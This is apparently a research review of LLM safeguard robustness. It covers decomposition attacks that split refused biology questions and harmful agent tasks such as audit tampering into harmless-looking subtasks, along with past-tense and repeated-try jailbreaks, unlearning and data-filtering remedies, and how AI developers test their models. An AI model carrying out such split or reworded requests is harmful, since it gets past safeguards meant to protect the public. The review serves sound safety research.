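Existing tests arguably can't measure whether answers to harmless-looking subtasks add up to a refused answer, because many of their tasks are easy enough for weak models, and capable models don't refuse the rest. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing.

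Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weaker models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and capable models can answer if they are willing. They had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidates based on WMDP, then filtered them:

1. Three capable models had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
2. A safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
3. Two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

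They then tested seven capable models on the 50 biology questions, allowing up to 12 calls to the model per question. The table compares direct requests, the best of four jailbreak methods for each model, and an improved form of decomposition.

| Capable model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
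| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

For GPT-5, decomposition raised accuracy by 49 percentage points over direct requests, but the user gained less than that. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so direct requests scored 1.3%, much lower than a user would score by guessing. Brown and colleagues report that the weaker model scored close to random guessing. If the questions have four options, as WMDP's do, the uplift as Brown and colleagues define it is about 26 points for GPT-5 and 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

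With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Decomposition clearly outperformed the jailbreaks only on GPT-5 and o3. It did worse than the jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less to begin with.

The models did not treat all the subquestions as harmless. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, yet the attack still succeeded about half the time. Refusing more subquestions might lower the success rate further, but it would also block more questions that honest users ask.

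Brown and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes it easier. When GPT-4.1 was willing to answer WMDP questions directly, splitting them lowered accuracy, so they attribute the gain on refused questions to the capable model's knowledge. But their baseline is a direct answer from the capable model. Jones and colleagues use a closer control, in which the weaker model also does every part, because it shows how much splitting alone helps that model.

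Another weakness is that the answer key is based on agreement between three language models, which could share the same mistake. The final answers were also multiple choice again.

### Whether more capable models add more

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that larger models can make scattered knowledge easier to combine, but do not create harmful knowledge from nothing. The paper compares this to a harmless robotics project, in which someone asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

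One study split each of 600 harmful goals into five subquestions and varied only the model that answered them. Across eight models, 89.7% of the replies contained no refusal, 7.2% were partial refusals and 3.2% were full refusals. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, a panel of language models tended to rate the combined answers from larger models as more useful. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the subquestions, yet its combined answers compared well with those of other models. A partial refusal may therefore leave enough information to be useful.

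Liao and colleagues caution that some of the judges agreed poorly with one another and that the experiments don't show how common such attacks are in practice.

They also prove a theorem about scale. Let R be the probability that the combined answers give a forbidden result, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that matches its training data perfectly. Then

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

where k is the number of subquestions and Δ is the model's excess loss on an answer, meaning its loss above the lowest possible. With five subquestions and a Δ of 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.16. But Δ covers the whole answer. If an answer has 200 tokens and the excess loss is 0.01 per token, Δ is 2 and the limit is 2.2, which is no limit at all because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The theorem therefore says little about answers of ordinary length.

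In their experiment with harmless instructions from WikiHow, they trained small models on facts that support each instruction but withheld the instruction itself. Wider models gave the withheld text a higher probability. But the training data also included the supporting facts for the comparison set of instructions, so this experiment also doesn't show that the facts made the difference. Showing that would require a comparison set whose supporting facts were left out of the training data.

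### Agent tasks, whole and split

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents, models that can use software to carry out tasks rather than only answer multiple-choice questions or write plans. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

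GPT-4o split the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, three to nine per task and six on average. The agent received each subtask in a new conversation, but its earlier changes to the files and databases remained. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check. About three quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a particular record was in a database, so these results depend less on a language model's judgement than most of the others.

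Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the subtasks were harmless by giving each one, without the rest of the task, to three safety classifiers. On average, the classifiers labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of them as harmless. One person checked a random sample of 150 and agreed with each classifier at least 94.7% of the time.

This check is limited because GPT-4o was told to write subtasks that a safety-trained model would not flag. The result confirms that the subtasks look harmless on their own, but some may be disguised parts of a harmful task. Without more context, it would be hard to make a model answer the disguised subtasks less often, but answering them is not correct in the way that answering a question about coats is.

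The table shows how often each agent completed the tasks and how often it refused. A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any of its subtasks.

| Agent | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Refused, whole | Refused, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 68.1% | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64.4% | 92.9% | 9.1% |
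| GLM-5.3 | 2.8% | 53.0% | 89.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 48.2% | 93.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 42.7% | 96.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% | 23.9% | 1.8% |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly all tasks given whole but completed 43% to 68% of those split into subtasks. Most of their failures on the split tasks came from errors, such as malformed commands, and at most 32% came from refusals.

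Splitting a task raises completion partly because the agent refuses less often and partly because the subtasks give it a plan. The effect of the plan is clearest with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which attempted most of the whole tasks. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse, and about 33% of the split ones. Some of the success on split tasks is therefore due to GPT-4o, which wrote the subtasks.

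GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller, older models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, after reading records of the runs. Extra refusals could also explain up to 11 of the 20 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5-mini, and up to 8 of the 25 points between Claude Opus 5 and the older Claude model. Each larger model was run only once, but the result gives some hope that newer models are better at refusing suspicious subtasks.

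As a baseline, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It never refused but completed none of the tasks, so removing refusals was not enough. But this is a small model from 2024, and people can download much better ones, such as GLM-5.3, which completed 53% of the split tasks. A version of GLM-5.3 that never refused might complete many of the whole tasks, which would reduce the gain from using a closed model.

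### Ordinary help or a safeguard failure

A developer could object that a model that answers harmless questions is working as intended, and one of Brown and colleagues' own examples supports this. Before a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he reportedly asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could have answered that question. The case shows that someone planning violence may ask ordinary questions, but not that the model made the attack easier.

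The objection is right about many individual replies. Answering a question about coats is not a failure, and if it counted as a leak, so would nearly every useful answer. But the assembly view is about the combined answers, and the objection doesn't settle how much more someone can do with them than with freely available sources.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this comparison the test of added risk for models whose weights anyone can download, and notes that most current evaluations don't make it systematically. The decomposition studies report gains over a weaker model working alone. That comparison is useful but incomplete, because a patient person with a search engine may do better than the weaker model.

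The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which would usually give a larger gain than a comparison with people who already have other AI tools. There is also no agreed point at which a gain becomes worrying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one developer sets a threshold of "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools but never defines "material".

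The gain also depends on what the tester counts as success. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a large gain in access to information but a low and uncertain gain across the full chain of practical steps. The laboratory trial with novices is consistent with this, as it found no clear benefit from having a model. The agent results are more worrying because the agent carries out the task itself, leaving the user with fewer practical steps.

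Jones and colleagues argue that developers need to keep reassessing a model after release, because each new model creates new combinations. A better free model could reduce the gain from combining models by doing the whole task alone, or increase it by making better use of a capable model's answers.

Where the gain is large, a developer can look at a user's requests together. This gives more evidence of intent than any single request, but it requires keeping and searching records of what people ask. The alternative is to make the model less helpful, which also has drawbacks. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at summarising server logs. It could help an attacker prepare material for a weaker model, but it could also help the server's owner notice the attack and fix the flaw.

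## Whether training or data removal can close the gap

If the coverage view is right, good enough training will stop leaks even in formats it did not include. So a remedy can help decide between the coverage and suppression views only if it is tested on formats its developers did not use to build it. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests doesn't help decide between them, because its effect on other formats is unknown.

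### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues call their method of redirecting one name to another Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR). To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, it takes four steps:

1. Run five sentences that mention King through the model. At one early layer, record the activation k inside the MLP and the layer's output h_King, both at the last token of his name, and average them over the sentences.
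2. Do the same with sentences about Trump to get h_Trump.
3. Calculate what the MLP would have to output for King's name to look like Trump's: v_new = v_old + (h_Trump − h_King).
4. Change one of the MLP's weight matrices so that k now produces v_new, while activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries still produce the same outputs as before.

The last step has an exact solution, so the method needs no training. One redirection took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for direct preference optimisation.

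The table shows the retained share for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. "Spelled out" means one character at a time. The last column gives the largest relative drop, across all formats, on facts the model should have kept.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Largest loss on other facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
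| Gradient ascent | 58% | 51% | 69% | 85% | 21% |
| NPO | 53% | 47% | 70% | 83% | 21% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 42% | 66% | 91% | 81% | 48% |
| ROCR | 29% | 40% | 62% | 71% | 8% |

ROCR removed the most in every format and did the least damage to other facts. But its results still depend heavily on the format, which the method was meant to avoid. If the model took King for Trump, it should do no better than chance when choosing among facts about King. Hints in the options may explain some of the 62%, but even with 35% as the chance level, the share would be 52%, well above the 29% for plain questions.

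A variant that redirects the name to a refusal instead of another person did even better on some formats, but its results varied more between formats and were best on plain questions. This fits the idea that a learned refusal is tied to the way people usually ask.

ROCR also makes the model say false things. The redirected model said that King's first novel was a book by Trump and that King grew up in Queens, New York. Such errors may be tolerable for a fact that nobody should ask about, but they could mislead people with legitimate questions. Ye and colleagues tested only famous people, and hazardous knowledge is rarely tied to a single name.

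### Weakening a fact at three points

Cascade, the method Yu and colleagues tested on five types of question, intervenes at three points between a question and its answer. It first finds the parts of the network that are more active on text to be forgotten (the forget set) than on text to be kept, and penalises the difference. It then compresses the activations for forget-set answers so that they are harder to tell apart. Finally, it lowers the probability of those answers, while ordinary training on other text protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

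Yu and colleagues argue that Cascade removes knowledge from the model instead of just suppressing its output. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, by leaving out one part of Cascade at a time.

| Version | Word overlap | Extraction strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Full Cascade | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Without the penalty on answers | 0.83 | 0.78 |
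| With only the penalty on answers | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The two internal steps achieve little without the penalty on answers, which is a form of gradient ascent, but they make that penalty much more effective than it is alone. The full method still leaves an extraction strength nearly three times that of a model never trained on information about the authors.

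Cascade looks better when compared with refusal training. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to say it didn't know the answers. Its word overlap fell to 0.03, but the average probability it gave the true answers fell only from 0.95 to 0.79. Cascade cut this probability to 0.16.

Cascade caused a moderate drop of 8% in a combined score for other knowledge on TOFU, and no drop in general knowledge in the WMDP cybersecurity test. Its training used the original TOFU questions, so the paraphrases, clues and extraction prompts were new to it. But these were all open-ended questions in English, and Yu and colleagues limit their claim about rewording to the prompts they tried.

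### Testing the worst of many wordings

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, including paraphrases placed after three answered questions on related facts. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts to be forgotten and to keep its original predictions on everything else.

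This resembles training a model to refuse, but the loss function is different. JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The Jensen-Shannon loss has its advantage at the start of training, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the ordinary KL loss pushes on the model's output scores with a total strength of about 2, while the Jensen-Shannon loss pushes with about 0.007. The loss that protects other knowledge has no effect yet because the model hasn't changed, so a strong push damages the model before that loss can counteract it.

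Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They trained on five paraphrases of each question and tested on 15 others. In the last column, 0.50 means a judge found the model's general replies as good as the original model's.

| Model | Forget set, worst wording | Related facts to keep | Quality of replies |
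| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12% | 59% | 0.37 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50% | 0.10 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

Over-refusal was low, at 4.2% of answers to related questions, including garbled replies. A version trained for longer answered only 3% of the forget set after further training on unrelated text or on the related facts. When the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics, accuracy on the other three reached 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

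These results count against the suppression view, under which hidden knowledge should return easily. They don't refute it, because recovery was still increasing with more retraining. The default version of JensUn, with half as much training, also recovered to 23% after retraining on the related facts.

Unlearning famous people did much more damage to the model's other knowledge. This test used JensUn to unlearn ten of them at once, from paragraphs of text instead of questions. Accuracy fell from 79% to 6% on plain questions and from 91% to 16% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, but the model also lost about 30% of its accuracy on facts it should have kept. The paraphrases were new, but most of them closely resemble the training questions. Singh and colleagues leave other languages and longer conversations to future work, and their historical questions were not multiple choice.

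### How the model first learned the fact

How much knowledge an unlearning method can remove also depends on how the model learned it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people, giving each fact in a single sentence in one version and in several paraphrases in another. They then unlearned some of the facts and tested the models with wordings the models had not seen.

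By the researchers' count, unlearning worked as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons when the model had learned the facts from paraphrases. This may be surprising, because a model that learned a fact in several wordings knows it more thoroughly. A plausible explanation is that paraphrases lead the model to store the fact in one shared form, which unlearning can target, instead of tying it to a particular sentence.

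The effect is small, though, as paraphrases raised the main measure by an average of only about 0.03. This measure compares how fast a model loses the chosen facts with how fast it loses the others. A score of 0.5 means it loses both at the same rate, and 1 would mean it loses only the chosen facts. The 48 comparisons also come from just 24 experiments, each scored in two ways.

A larger problem appeared when the models learned from short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. The measure mostly stayed close to 0.5, so unlearning removed both kinds of fact almost equally. It rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the researchers unlearned everything about a person, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when each biography was a list of separate sentences.

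These were all fine-tuned models, and nobody has confirmed the effect for facts learned in pretraining. If it holds there, hazardous biology will be harder to unlearn, because it appears in the same papers as harmless biology. Wu and colleagues suggest separating likely targets from other material before training. Developers rarely know that early which private facts about individuals they will need to remove, but they do know which weapons material to target, so they could leave that text out altogether.

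### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's unlearning texts. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which clears about 92% of documents at almost no cost.
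2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about hazardous biology.

The full process took less than 1% of the training computation. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The coverage view barely applies to data filtering, because a filter isn't built around any question format. If the model never learned the material, rewording a question shouldn't bring it out. The researchers tested this on WMDP's biology questions, both as multiple choice and by scoring the words of each option. They also dropped multiple-choice questions that other models could answer from the options alone, after finding that always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original set.

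Filtered models scored close to chance when judged on the words of the answers. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, lowered those scores further.

Filtering's clearest advantage was against retraining, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover and an attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, and their scores stayed low. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

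Two failed experiments also support the artefact view. Directly altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the words, perhaps because it made them better at multiple choice in general. When the researchers added biology texts with deliberate errors to the training data, the filtered models' scores often went up. The models couldn't have learned the right answers from false texts, so these gains probably came from clues in the questions. A higher WMDP score after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that hidden knowledge has returned.

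Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text may not need the model much. The model may still help, though, if it can explain a long, technical text or combine it with other sources.

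The researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. They tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP. Neither test therefore covers the subjects where legitimate users have the most to lose. Filtering also requires training a new model, so it can't repair an existing one.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

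A safeguard that judges the reply could work wherever the knowledge comes from, including a document in the prompt. OpenAI introduced such a method, called *safe-completion* training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught a model to decide which requests to answer and which to refuse. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question but refused a more suspicious-sounding wording of it.

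In the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, with the reward

r = h × s

Suppose the policy is to keep Mirela Oostkamp's home address private. A reply that gives the address has an s of 0 and so a reward of 0, even if the user only asked for directions there from the station. A bare refusal might have an s of 1 and an h of 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. Offering to forward a letter to her publisher might keep s at 1 and raise h to 0.6, for a reward of 0.6.

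The score should therefore depend less on how innocent the request sounds. Wording still matters, though, because the policy calls for a refusal when a user states an intention to do harm, even if it would otherwise allow the same general information. The coverage problem also remains, because training can only score replies to the prompts it includes. The model must still recognise an unsafe reply in a format it hasn't practised.

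Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare the two kinds of training in a pair of otherwise matched models, and to compare GPT-5 with o3. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and kept safety about the same when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers argue that the extra failures were less serious.

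Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Safe-completion training therefore seems to reduce how much helpfulness is lost to safety. GPT-5 improved on o3 by more, but those two models differ in many other ways.

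GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe reply equally would not show this improvement.

The comparison doesn't break the results down by format, but other researchers' tests of GPT-5 give some idea of how format affects them. GPT-5 did well on Chen and colleagues' original multiple-choice questions, but so did Claude Sonnet 4, so safe-completion training may not be the reason. GPT-5.1, which presumably had similar training, gave far more unsafe replies to Said and Sani's English prompts when they were written in the past tense than in the present tense. The policy allows broad overviews of known criminal methods, so OpenAI might consider some of those replies acceptable. Even so, training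 these models by judging their replies has clearly not stopped a prompt's wording from affecting how they respond.

It also does not address decomposition, where each reply may be safe on its own. A more cautious method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal boundary and is designed to make refusals more constructive.

### The result that would decide

No remedy has yet passed a broad test on formats left out of its training.

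| Remedy | Tested on new formats | Result | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCR | Yes, four | Much more remains in multiple choice and spelled-out answers than in plain questions | False statements; up to 8% lower on other facts |
| Cascade | Reworded open questions | Almost no exact answers | 8% lower on other knowledge |
| JensUn | Paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank sentences | 0% on historical facts; 6% to 16% on famous people | From 4 points to about 30% of accuracy on other facts |
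| Filtering | Two formats, neither used to build it | Near chance when scored on words, but supplied text still works | A new model; possible loss of legitimate biology |
| Safe completions | Not separately | Safer replies when intent is unclear | Small decline on some malicious requests |

A method that trains on a few formats, such as English questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, would strongly support the coverage view if it also worked on multiple choice, translations, code and chained questions. Working should mean that the model does no better on those formats than one that never had the knowledge, and loses at most a point or two on other tasks. The suppression view would look stronger if training on each new format prevented leaks only in that format, or if general protection always came with large losses on other tasks.

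JensUn comes closest to the first result, but the formats it was tested on are too similar. ROCR looks more like the second, because it targets the concept but still leaks knowledge when the answer takes a different form. Even if a method succeeded completely across formats, retraining might still bring the knowledge back.

This test used to lack a model that had never learned hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models along with an unfiltered one of the same design. Researchers could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare it with the filtered ones in every format, although some hazardous text may have slipped through the filter.

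## What a test of safeguards needs beyond direct requests

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful direct requests, once each, and the judge finds no harmful replies. If the requests were randomly sampled from a larger set, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of that set would succeed, because a 3% success rate would produce 100 harmless replies only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). This result applies only to direct requests of the same kind, with the same model version, settings and judge.

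To conclude that the model is safe in use, the tester also has to assume that the success rate does not depend on format. Let w be the share of harmful requests that users make in a given format, and r the success rate in that format. The overall rate is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A direct test measures the success rate r for only one request format. That r is a good estimate of the overall rate R if the other formats have similar rates or are rarely used. Suppose 90% of harmful requests to GPT-4o in 2024 were direct, with a success rate of 1%, and the other 10% were in the past tense, with a success rate of 57%. R would be 6.6%, and 86% of the harmful answers would come from the past-tense requests. For a user who knows which format works best, the success rate would be the highest r, 57%.

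### The same items in two formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much safety scores depend on format. The experiment used 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open version, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered every version once in a single call and once through three calls whose answers a fourth call combined, for a total of 4,400 replies.

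| Benchmark | What a high score means | Multiple choice | Open | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Answers free of social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | Correct facts, with no safety content | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

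Models looked safer on the open-ended versions and more knowledgeable on the multiple-choice ones. Asking the same questions in a different format can also change which model looks safer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but 15 points lower in the open-ended version (60.0% to 75.0%). There were only 70 sycophancy items, so neither lead is certain.

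Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole testing procedure, not to format alone, because software read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. Three of the 50 MMLU questions were also faulty in their open form because they still referred to the missing options, and dropping them reduced the single-call gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points. Gringras settled the design before collecting the data but labels the experiment exploratory.

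None of the items tests hazardous knowledge, so these gaps can't be used to correct a score on WMDP or JailbreakBench. The gaps are in the same direction as Chen and colleagues' results, in which models gave more harmful answers when told to choose an option. A multiple-choice score still shows how a model behaves on multiple-choice questions, so Gringras's description of single-format safety scores as "uninterpretable" is too strong. The results do support Gringras's recommendation to report both formats.

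A product can also change the format without the tester noticing. In the main part of the study, Gringras scored 60,112 replies from six models, which worked either alone or inside a *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work. Two kinds of scaffold changed average safety by less than one point. A third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into subquestions, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers in a final call.

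In a sample of 150 of these runs, half the original questions had lettered options, but almost none of the separate calls received them. The final call therefore had to choose an option using answers written without the options. When Gringras gave every call the options, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety, and Llama 4 recovered none. A company that tests a model on multiple-choice questions and then sells it inside such a scaffold has tested a different format from the one its product uses.

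### Asking again

A user who gets a refusal can try again. If k tries are independent and each works with probability p, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Requests reworded in the past tense worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time on the first try. If every request had that same chance, 20 tries would succeed more than 99.9999% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that 88% of requests worked within 20 tries, so the chance must vary between requests. Both figures would fit if 88 out of 100 requests each worked 65% of the time and the other 12 never worked.

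An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often repeated tries will succeed. If the rate is 10%, every request might work one time in ten, and 20 tries at each would then draw at least one harmful reply for 88% of the requests. Or a tenth of the requests might always work and the rest never work, and 20 tries at each would then succeed for only 10%. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the tester publishes the number of tries and harmful replies for each request.

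Results for each request also show how much a user gains by trying a second format. If one format works on 34% of requests and another on 40%, a user who tries both might succeed on anywhere from 40% to 74%, depending on how many requests work in both formats. If the requests are too dangerous to publish, a tester can number them and list the results for each number.

A high average can also hide a subject on which a model's safeguards often fail. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, but failed to do so more than a quarter of the time when the requests were about illegal and controlled substances.

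### Measuring leaks over many samples

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to unlearning. Most unlearning tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears in a greedy test can still appear for some users.

Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies to the same question. If each reply either leaks or does not, this is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks. To estimate it, the researchers sample n replies, count the c that leak, and calculate

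leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain no leak. Suppose 2 of 200 replies name Mirela Oostkamp's birthplace. Then leak@1 is 1%, but leak@128 is 87%.

The table shows results for a small Llama model on TOFU, with 200 replies sampled per question and no tokens excluded from sampling. A second model classified each reply by whether it implied the true answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples replies during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

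| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on these authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That is hard to conclude from the raw figures, because the model in the second row has nothing to leak and still reaches 62.2%. With 128 tries, it presumably guesses some answers correctly, and the scoring model may accept some wrong ones.

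A fairer calculation replaces chance in the retained share with the score of the model that never learned the facts:

(unlearned − never learned) / (before unlearning − never learned)

For NPO, this gives 31% with one try, 40% with 16 and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling brings out more of the knowledge NPO failed to remove, but much less than the raw 74.5% suggests. BLUR-NPO's scores stay below those of the model that never learned the facts, so this test gives no evidence that it leaks.

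Multiple-choice questions need this correction even more, because a model that picks letters at random has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries.

Leakage also depends on sampling settings. One common setting, top-p, limits the model to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With that total set at 20%, leakage barely rose with more tries. A developer who controls this setting can therefore reduce such leaks without changing the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose another setting.

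### What developers and institutes test now

Developers describe their safety tests in a *system card*, a report published with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that go well beyond direct requests. One uses conversations modelled on difficult ones from real users, and another checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. In some conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation.

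To test Astra against jailbreaks, OpenAI had other models write a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training data, so that half better tests whether the training carries over to new attacks. A harder test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers during a conversation. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in n attempts, so OpenAI's results already cover users who keep trying.

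In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a single rate doesn't show what the 8.5% of requests that succeeded had in common. The card's description of the fixed prompts names the areas of risk but not the formats, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the prompts include past-tense questions or code, or how often each format succeeded. OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the results describe the model's own refusals. Getting harmful help from the product should be harder than it was in the tests.

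Anthropic's cards also center on single requests. The contents list of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows separate tests for harmful and harmless single requests, along with harder versions. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests and an unusually low rate of refusing harmless ones. Anthropic also tests longer conversations.

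The unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview report describes minimal differences between the seven languages tested. This fits the view that refusals of direct requests now carry over well between languages, at least in Anthropic's models, but the result doesn't show whether they carry over to the many other languages people use.

In its contribution to the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for monitors that read a model's reasoning to catch misuse or misbehaviour. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and makes no claim about whether Astra evades monitors.

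SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biological knowledge, its refusals and its performance on longer tasks. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains to help instead of refusing. Comparing the two versions can show whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of ability. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, but with them it did about the same.

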